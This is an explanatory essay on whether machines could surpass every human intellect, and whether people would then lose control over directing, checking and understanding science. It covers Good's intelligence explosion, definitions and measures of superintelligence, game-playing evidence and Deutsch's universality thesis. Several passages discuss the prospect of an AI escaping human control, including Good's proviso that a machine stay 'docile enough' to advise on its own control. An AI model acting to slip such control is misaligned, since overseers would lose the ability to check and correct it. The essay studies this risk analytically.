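# Whether machine intelligence could exceed every human intellect, and what that would mean for human control over science

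## The claim and the background it needs

For almost as long as electronic computers have existed, some of the people who work on them have expected machines to out-think every human being and take over scientific discovery. The expectation combines two claims:

1. Machines could become more intelligent than any human being.
2. People would then no longer direct, check or understand the discovery of new knowledge.

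Claim 1 concerns ability and claim 2 concerns control, and a gap in ability does not by itproduce a loss of control. The head of a large laboratory usually knows less about a given experiment than the junior researcher who runs it, but can still demand an explanation, order a repeat or stop the experiment. Claim 2 follows from claim 1 only if such arrangements would break down between people and machines, for example because people could not test the machines' results, could not follow their explanations, or would lose the means or the wish to refuse. Claim 2 could also come true without claim 1, for example if machines no cleverer than a competent graduate student produced results faster than people could check them.

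### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, made a version of both claims on the radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC Home Service programme The '51 Society, he said he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do" and asked where that would leave people. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought the species would still feel humbled. In that situation claim 1 is true and claim 2 is only partly true, because people who can turn a machine off can refuse its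 results, but that power doesn't help them judge whether the results are right.

The fuller argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine (later writers mostly say "superintelligence") as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that human intelligence would fall far behind. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement could be harder than the last, even for a machine that designs better than any person. Good concluded that the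 first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Most of the dispute over claim 2 concerns that proviso, to which Good gave half a sentence. It makes human control depend on advice from a machine whose intellect would far exceed ours, and people would have no obvious way to tell whether the advice was sound. Good guessed that the machine might be worth a million times what the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth to the world, "although the sign is uncertain".

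Good had applied the idea to science some years earlier. In a research lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". He thought this could lead to Utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines dealt with the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected giant strides every month in fields such as medicine, and thought that "human scientists might have to take a back seat". He wanted a single machine of this kind, controlled by the United Nations. In both texts, people hand over the work voluntarily because the machines do it better. Between 1959 and 1965, Good named three safeguards (a benevolent aim, international control and a docile temperament)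 but wrote no more than a few sentences about each. An editor of the 1962 volume also raised a doubt about claim 1, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields, such as psychical research, because they can draw clues from experiences that do not translate into machine language.

Good's dates were wrong. In 1959 he estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or roughly 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the century. These misses suggest that he underestimated the engineering, but his argument doesn't depend on a date. His predictions about the design were fairly accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a good command of ordinary language, which would learn much as a child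 does, from positive and negative reinforcement. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. Until such a machine existed, he wrote in 1965, the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines working very closely together.

### Frontier models, agents and proof assistants

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models have been among them. Each is an artificial neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers, so engineers don't choose them individually.

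Training begins with predicting text. The developer runs writing through the network, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares this prediction with the token that did come next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1, and a probability of 1/1024 gives a penalty of 10. The program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words. To predict the next line of a worked proof at all well, a network has to learn something about how proofs work, and to predict a chemistry textbook it has to learn something about chemistry.

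A model at this stage continues text plausibly but solves problems unreliably. Developers then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and people's ratings. For harder reasoning, they next use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or a piece of software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, writing out its working each time. In a modern form of Good's positive and negative reinforcement, the checking program scores the attempts and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful kinds of working more probable.

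The method favours fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark thousands of attempts in an hour, over those such as ecology, where one field trial may take years to produce a result. Because the score depends on whether the answer is right, it does not by itself reward working that a person could follow. Good partly anticipated this in a note to the 1962 essay, where he suggested that people would tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

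By itself, a model only produces text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory equipment. It works in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command based on that result. An agent working on a mathematical problem might run a program to test a conjecture on small cases, find a counterexample, weaken the conjecture, search the literature for a similar lemma and try again. It might do this for hours or days without anyone watching each step.

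Proof assistants belong to an older style of computing. The user, who may be a person or an AI model, writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software checks every logical step. The main example here is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify that computer programs would work as intended. Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. A mathematical statement is treated as a type, roughly a specification of the object that a program must return, and a proof is a program that returns such an object. If the program meets the specification, the proof is valid. A small section of code called the kernel checks this, starting from basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to the *Hindustan Times*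 article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The main difference between the kernel and an AI model is that the kernel does not estimate how convincing a proof looks. Lean cannot check whether the code states the theorem that mathematicians had in mind, so experts still have to read the statement.

A machine's proof can be easy for people to follow. Good's 1962 essay describes a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Schoolbook proofs usually add a line down the middle of the triangle. The program's proof instead compares the triangle AOB, with its apex at O, to the same triangle read in reverse, BOA. OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O equals itself, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. Good thought that some of these early machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have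 found. But a formal proof, one complete enough for software to check, can run to millions of lines.

### The ordinary course of a scientific result

First, somebody chooses a question. A university, a company or a funding body then provides resources such as salaries, instruments and computer time. A researcher finds a result, and others check it by reading the argument closely or repeating the experiment. People come to understand it, meaning they can explain why it holds and apply the explanation to new cases. A journal publishes it, and other people use it in their own research, in medicine or in industry.

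The Clay Mathematics Institute has written much of this sequence into its rules. It chose seven famous problems and offers $1 million for the solution of each. The International Business Times reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, won general acceptance among mathematicians and stood for at least two years after publication. The delay gives readers time to find mistakes.

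Real cases often depart from this order, with use coming before understanding or proof. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.

Claim 2 combines several claims about these stages. Directing science means choosing the questions and allocating the resources. Checking and understanding are separate activities, and people could lose one and keep the other. Claim 2 covers every stage except finding the result. A machine could do all of the finding while people still chose the problems, tested the answers and taught them to students, in which case claim 2 would be false however intelligent the machine was.

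In 2026 AI models began to find many of the solutions to well-known problems in mathematics. The newsletter Understanding AI dates the run of results from May, when OpenAI announced that a model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven, and in October it released several hundred results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Within a day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid. The speed surprised professional forecasters, a group of whom had told the Forecasting Research Institute that there was a 10% chance of another Clay problem being solved by the end of the year. Although the Riemann proof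 has been checked, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, observed that no human yet fully understands it, and Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, said that its prize rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to the International Business Times in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All of these results come from a field in which a computer can check the answer. Understanding AI allows that the ability behind them may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model might still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding even if it could solve the hardest problems in number theory.

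## What it would mean to exceed every human intellect

Good wrote of a machine that would surpass any person "however clever", but a machine could do that in at least three senses:

- It is better overall than each person taken singly.
- It is better at every task than the best person at that task.
- It is better than all of humanity working together.

A machine could meet one of these standards and fail the others. Nobody is an expert in every field, so a machine that reached ordinary expert level in all of them would have a wider range than any person but would still be less capable than the leading specialist in each. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls such a machine arguably a form of superintelligence, but reserves the word for something much stronger.

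### Three tasks and two scientists

Suppose science consists of proof, experiment design and planning, which here means deciding what to work on and in what order. A machine and two people take a test in each, scored out of 100.

| | Proof | Experiment design | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 40 | 75 |
| Person A | 90 | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Person B | 50 | 80 | 86 | 72 |
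| Best human score | 90 | 80 | 86 | 85.3 |

The machine has a higher average than either person, so it is better overall than each of them. But B plans far better than the machine does, so the machine does not beat the best person at every task. The two people working together also outscore it, averaging 85.3 if A does the proofs and B does the rest.

The averages depend on the choice to give each task a weight of one third. If planning counts for half and the other tasks for a quarter each, the machine scores 95/4 + 90/4 + 40/2 = 66.25, against 70.5 for A and 75.5 for B. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the machine falls behind B once planning counts for more than about 37% of the total, and behind A above about 40%. A committee deciding which telescope to build has good reason to weight planning heavily, but mathematicians translating old theorems into Lean do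 not. The two groups could therefore disagree about whether the machine is cleverer than A without either making a mistake.

If one side dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every task compared and better on at least one, no weighting can put it behind. The machine would dominate both A and B if its planning score rose from 40 to 87. If a rival leads on even one task, someone who cares only about that task can still rank the rival first. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar formal definition, in which a superhuman machine must outperform a human player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any. Human experts must also not judge its play below average, a condition that helps with games in which both sides can gain and "superhuman" has no obvious meaning.

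Under dominance, the first two standards are nearly the same, because a machine that is at least as good as everyone at everything is also at least as good as the best person at each thing. It might still fall short of humanity as a whole, since the members of a group can catch each other's errors and divide up a problem that would take one person several lifetimes.

### Tools, time and reliability

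All three comparisons depend on what help the people get. A pocket calculator beats an unaided person at arithmetic but only matches a person who has a calculator. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, leave open whether the people should have tools and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, a scientist in the comparison should have a microscope, a computer and a proof assistant. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ so much in education and access to tools.

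Tools matter most when a machine is compared with humanity as a whole, because humanity's tools include every machine that people have built. If people may use the machine being tested, or build another like it, they can never lose. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting people to the technology of 2010, with which they could not build a superintelligence first and hand it the problem. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with that technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Tens of thousands of people is roughly the size of a whole specialised research field, so this is a demanding standard, though beating the same people would be harder still if they had the tools of 2026.

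Whether AI agents or people do better can also depend on the time limit. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts in two hours, but people outscored the agents two to one in 32 hours, according to 2025 Stanford figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

A machine's best performance can be much better than its usual performance. Suppose a model proves a certain kind of theorem on 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts and a proof assistant checks them all, the chance of at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Now suppose an agent runs a 50-step experiment, gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot detect its errors. The chance that the whole experiment is right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Occasional success is enough for the proof because the checker can easily discard failed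 attempts, but the agent has to be reliable at every step because its errors go undetected.

Reliability is also hard to judge from outside. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and a similar-looking one confidently but wrongly, so a model that does very well on average is still difficult to use. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects other irregularities from earlier research, including cases in which accuracy fell as a model did more computation.

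### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

The best-known definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The comparison is with the best person in each domain, so a machine that performs only at expert level does not qualify. "Virtually all" allows exceptions of any kind, so a machine that was bad only at planning research might still count. Someone also has to decide which domains are of interest.

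Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy summarises in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). A speed superintelligence resembles a human mind but runs faster. A collective superintelligence resembles a large group of people. A quality superintelligence does things people cannot do.

**Speed.** Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's last theorem. A mind like his, running a thousand times faster, would need about two and a half days. The same mind would save very little time on a clinical trial that follows patients for five years, because it would still have to wait five years for the results.

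Machine intelligence could exceed every human intellect collectively, through many copies working together. About a hundred mathematicians spent several decades on the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills tens of thousands of journal pages. A million copies of a competent algebraist could divide such a proof among themselves and might finish it quickly. They would do much worse on a problem that needed one unusual idea, since whatever made one copy miss the idea would probably make the others miss it too. Present systems that combine several language models have the same weakness because, as *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* points out, they typically use replicas of one model with the same biases.

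**Quality superintelligence** is the hardest form to illustrate, because any example that people can follow is partly within their reach. A chimpanzee would never prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, however long it had, and a quality superintelligence would similarly be able to do things that people never could. Morris and colleagues suggest that such a machine might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. These are doubtful examples, since people with good enough instruments and software might manage both.

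Yampolskiy argues that a truly general AI could take all three forms, which would make general intelligence and superintelligence the same thing. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also combines the forms in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He defines superintelligence by feats that no collection of humans can perform. His bare minimum is a large number of machines, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. The distinction between the forms is still useful for thinking about control over science, because fast or numerous machines could produce more results than people could check, while a quality superintelligence might produce one short result that no specialist could follow.

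### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale instead of a single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale grades performance and separately records whether a system is narrow (able to handle a clearly defined set of tasks) or general (able to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and learn new ones).

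| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

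The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a machine that writes proofs is ranked against mathematicians, not all adults. The step from level 4 to level 5 is larger than it looks, because in a field of 100,000 researchers, a machine at the 99th percentile still has 1,000 people above it, and they may well produce many of the field's most important results.

A general system at level 5 is an artificial superintelligence on this scale. Some narrow systems have already reached level 5. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any scientist can. Biologists still choose which proteins to study and can test a predicted shape in the laboratory, so they have kept control of their field even though AlphaFold outperforms them at this task.

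To earn a level, a general system has to reach it on most tasks. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, and they do not specify it. They rate what a system can do under good conditions, which may be more than its users get from it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best results.

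*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has a stricter top level. The machine must beat teams of experts in every family of tasks, under identical constraints and by a statistically significant margin. The test divides the machine's average lead by its standard error, with a typical threshold of 2. Suppose the machine leads by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 across tasks. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 15/√25 = 3 and the ratio is 1.3, so the machine fails. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 1.5 and the ratio is 2.7, so it passes with the same lead. A statistically significant lead can therefore be too small to satisfy Bostrom's "greatly exceeds".

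### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Their informal definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be any game, puzzle or job that gives the agent observations and rewards. Their formal definition is a single number:

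Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
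- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth, and 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

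An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 13 bits has a weight of 1/8192. An agent that is perfect in the simpler environment and useless in the other scores 0.125 on the pair, while an agent with the opposite abilities scores about 0.0001. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore gets a very low score, because it could play one fairly complex game and do nothing else. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

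Nobody knows a human being's score on Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, and nobody can calculate it, because the measure depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no program can compute in general. Legg and Hutter suspected that the score might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

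The choice of reference machine is another problem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translating program, so switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But even a 20-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Legg and Hutter accepted that a switch could change which of two agents ranked higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

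In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence can depend on the weights given to different environments. They take any computable agent, however foolish, and construct weights that strongly favour one environment. That environment behaves normally as long as the actions match those of the chosen agent, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. With suitable weights of this kind, the chosen agent scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, while an AIXI designed for a different reference machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

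Their weights are contrived, and nobody would adopt them for a real comparison. But the result is the three-task example on a larger scale, since 2^(−K(μ)) weights tasks and a different weighting can give a different order. Leike and Hutter saw no agreed way to choose one natural reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and uses an economic argument to reject Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

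Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, roughly because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second. A claim that machines are superior to people therefore needs a narrower set of tasks. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), even AIXI would be a bad choice of driver on Earth, because it lacks the knowledge of our particular environment that ordinary self-driving software starts with.

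### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has more than one dimension. He complained that technical people, including Bostrom, draw intelligence as a single line from small animals up to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels.

Kelly is right that intelligence has more than one dimension, especially in machines. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general factor called *g*. The pattern need not hold for machines. Legg and Hutter point out that a set of programs written for standard IQ questions might score fairly well and be almost useless at anything else.

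The comparison can still be meaningful. Size has several dimensions too, and an elephant is bigger than a mouse in all of them. With many dimensions, some pairs have no overall order, such as the machine and B in the example, but others do because one leads on every dimension. Kelly could reply that such pairs become rarer as the number of dimensions grows. A machine with an even chance of leading on each of ten independent abilities would have only about a one in a thousand chance of leading on all ten.

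But the abilities of present AI systems seem correlated. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the systems differ in overall level across eight abilities but share broadly the same relative strengths and weaknesses, with language and factual memory among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest. If that pattern lasts, better systems will tend to be better at everything, and whether they exceed people in every ability will depend on their weakest ones.

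In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence only seems general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has long objected to the phrase "general intelligence". Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but in their view he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. They also cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. With limited resources, they expect a machine that handles both protein folding and laundry folding to be worse at protein folding than a specialist.

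Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to an earlier version of the argument that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but machines could still surpass people. The chess example assumes that a machine can be better than every human at a task. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to build AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to measure it by how fast it learns. They have a good argument against building one machine to be best at everything, but a collection of specialized machines could still outperform scientists at each part of their work.

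Both objections are also much weaker when the comparison covers only the tasks that science needs, such as choosing a question, designing an experiment, finding a result, checking it and explaining it. A machine could exceed every scientist without being able to fold laundry, but it would have to learn unfamiliar kinds of task, because research keeps producing them. Legg and Hutter observed that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

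### Which comparisons matter for control, and when

A machine that is better overall than any one person matters least for control over science, because no single person controls science now. A machine that is better than the best person at a particular task matters more, but how much depends on the task. If it surpasses everyone at finding proofs, control depends on whether people with proof assistants can check those proofs, which is often easier than finding them. If it surpasses everyone at choosing problems and allocating resources, people have less reason to keep those decisions for themselves. For science as a whole, the machine should be compared with the community of scientists and all its tools. The machine's reliability matters wherever checking its work is slow or expensive.

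Genewein and colleagues considered but did not adopt another definition, which counts a machine as superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. Scientists could add almost nothing to such a machine's cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues say it would still need people to produce results that people find useful and worthwhile, which suggests that people could still choose the questions.

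A machine may meet these standards at different times. Suppose the machine in the example improves at planning by 10 points a year, while its other scores and those of A and B stay the same.

| Standard | Planning score needed | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average than A and than B | More than 31 | Already met |
| The same, with planning worth half | More than 58.5 | 1.9 |
| Higher average than the best human scores | More than 71 | 3.1 |
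| At least equal to the best person at every task | 86 | 4.6 |

The human scores could also change. If better tools raised B's planning score by 2 points a year, the machine would need about 5.8 years to catch up instead of 4.6. A forecast that machines will exceed every human by a certain year is therefore hard to assess unless the forecaster specifies the tasks, the people and their tools. The choice of standard would hardly matter if progress were fast enough. At 10 points a week instead of 10 points a year, the machine would meet every standard in the table in less than five weeks.

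## Whether the best human minds are near the limit of what is possible

Claim 1 depends on the premise, unrelated to engineering, that human intelligence is not the highest possible. If the best scientists were close to the limit, a machine could match them and perhaps work more cheaply, but it could not far surpass them.

The modest version of the premise requires only that Bostrom's speed or collective superintelligence is possible, and few people dispute it. The radical version holds that some quality superintelligence could understand things that no person ever could. Philosophers and physicists disagree about the radical version, which matters for claim 2 because a person who is merely slow can eventually catch up.

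### The brain as hardware

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one high-end AI chip, hundreds of megawatts for a large data centre |
| Size | About 1.3 litres | Up to several large buildings |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres per second | About 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | At most several hundred nerve impulses per second | Billions of cycles per second |
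| Reading | About a billion words in a 40-year career | Trillions of words in training |
| Passing on a skill | Years of teaching for each person | Copying a file |

The reading figure assumes 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, which is more than almost anyone manages.

A signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers 300 kilometres in the same time, so a machine that wide could have the same internal delay as a human brain. Brains can't grow much, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal and the body has to fuel an organ that already uses a lot of energy.

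Evolution also did not select for the greatest possible intelligence. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) summarises the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that natural selection solves problems in an organism's immediate surroundings adequately and with few resources. Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to leave descendants. It would be a strange coincidence if this process had produced the highest intelligence that physics allows.

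These figures describe the resources a machine could have, but not how much intelligence those resources would produce. An African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human one, most of them in the cerebellum, but elephants cannot do physics. The human brain also uses data far more efficiently than present AI models do, since a child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions of words.

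For science, the most important difference between human and machine minds is probably that machine minds can be copied. When an experienced crystallographer retires, most of her skill goes with her, and her successors spend years rebuilding it. If a mind as good as hers could run on a computer, nothing in physics would prevent a million copies from working day and night. The modest version of the premise would then be true even if no machine ever had a better idea than the best human.

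### Chess, Go and draughts

Games provide more direct evidence, because they show machines beating the best people at something that people had tried very hard to do well. Chess players measure the gap with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. With equal ratings, D is 0 and E is 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 700 points, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so E is about 0.98. Over 100 games the stronger player would expect about 98 points, for example from 96 wins and four draws.

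Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player, is rated roughly 2,840 in classical chess. The engine Stockfish is rated roughly 3,650 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, where engines play one another. If the two ratings are treated as comparable, the gap of about 800 points gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.99 per game against Carlsen.

But the two ratings come from different pools of players. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Engines and leading players would have to play many serious games against each other to connect the pools, and they rarely do. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost a match to the program Deep Fritz by 4–2 in 2006, and engines have improved a great deal since. Nobody doubts that Stockfish would beat Carlsen, but the exact gap is uncertain.

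In Go, where skill can be measured more cleanly, the best human play was evidently far below what was possible. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4–1. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without studying any human games, beat the version that had played Lee by 100–0.

The best human draughts player came much closer to perfect play than the best chess players have. Marion Tinsley, the greatest player of the game's American and British form, lost fewer than ten games in about four decades. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so even a perfect machine might not have beaten Tinsley often. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly. How far people fall short of the best possible performance therefore depends on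 the task, and some parts of science probably leave less room than chess does to improve on the best humans.

Science also lacks much of what made machines so strong at games. In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole position, and the result is undisputed. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, which is how DeepMind's AlphaZero could play 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Biologists have no perfect simulator of a cell, and nobody can score a choice of research question after an hour. Proving a given theorem in the proof assistant Lean is fairly close to a game, because the rules are fixed and Lean's kernel can check the proof, but deciding which theorem is worth proving is much less like one.

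A large lead on average can also hide a serious weakness. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a program far stronger than any professional. He exploited its tendency to misjudge certain large encircled groups of stones, which another program had discovered by searching for weaknesses. A machine doing science with a similar weakness might outperform every scientist for years before anyone found the flaw.

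### Deutsch's argument that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds the thesis of explanatory universality, that human beings can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He accepts that machines could be faster than people and remember more, but denies that they could understand anything people could not.

The thesis draws heavily on the work of Turing, who argued in a 1937 paper that one programmable machine could carry out any algorithmic process, given enough memory and time (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Deutsch extended the idea to nature with the principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. Scientific American's *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* gives supernovas and the Big Bang as examples. Nielsen warns in *Interesting problems* that the principle looks "deceptively obvious"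 when stated.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *David Deutsch*, Deutsch applied universality to minds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a universal computer, so only its speed and memory limit the programs it can run.
2. People can extend both, because they can use the technology that makes a machine think faster or remember more.
3. If some special part of the brain is responsible for, say, mathematical insight, it works by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could send the same signals in a person who lacked that part.
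4. Understanding an explanation is a matter of running the right program.
5. So no machine or extraterrestrial can understand something that people cannot in principle understand.

Premise 1 has good support. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a patient person with enough paper can follow any program, including the arithmetic inside a frontier model. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about two trillion operations to produce one. A person working at ten seconds per operation could produce the same token, but it would take about 630,000 years.

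Premise 4, which Deutsch leaves mostly implicit, is much less secure. The person with the pencil could eventually produce an answer in a language she does not speak without understanding a word of it. The philosopher John Searle used a similar example in 1980 to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* also objects that a person's understanding involves more than being a universal computer.

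Deutsch could reply that the pencil-and-paper program runs on the paper and not in the person's mind, and that she would understand the answer if engineers put the program into her brain. He made a similar point about apes, which he thinks could in principle have a human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to their neurons. That may be true, but it makes his thesis less important in practice. If even an ape can understand quantum mechanics in this sense, being able to understand a proof in principle will not help a mathematician who must soon decide whether to rely on it.

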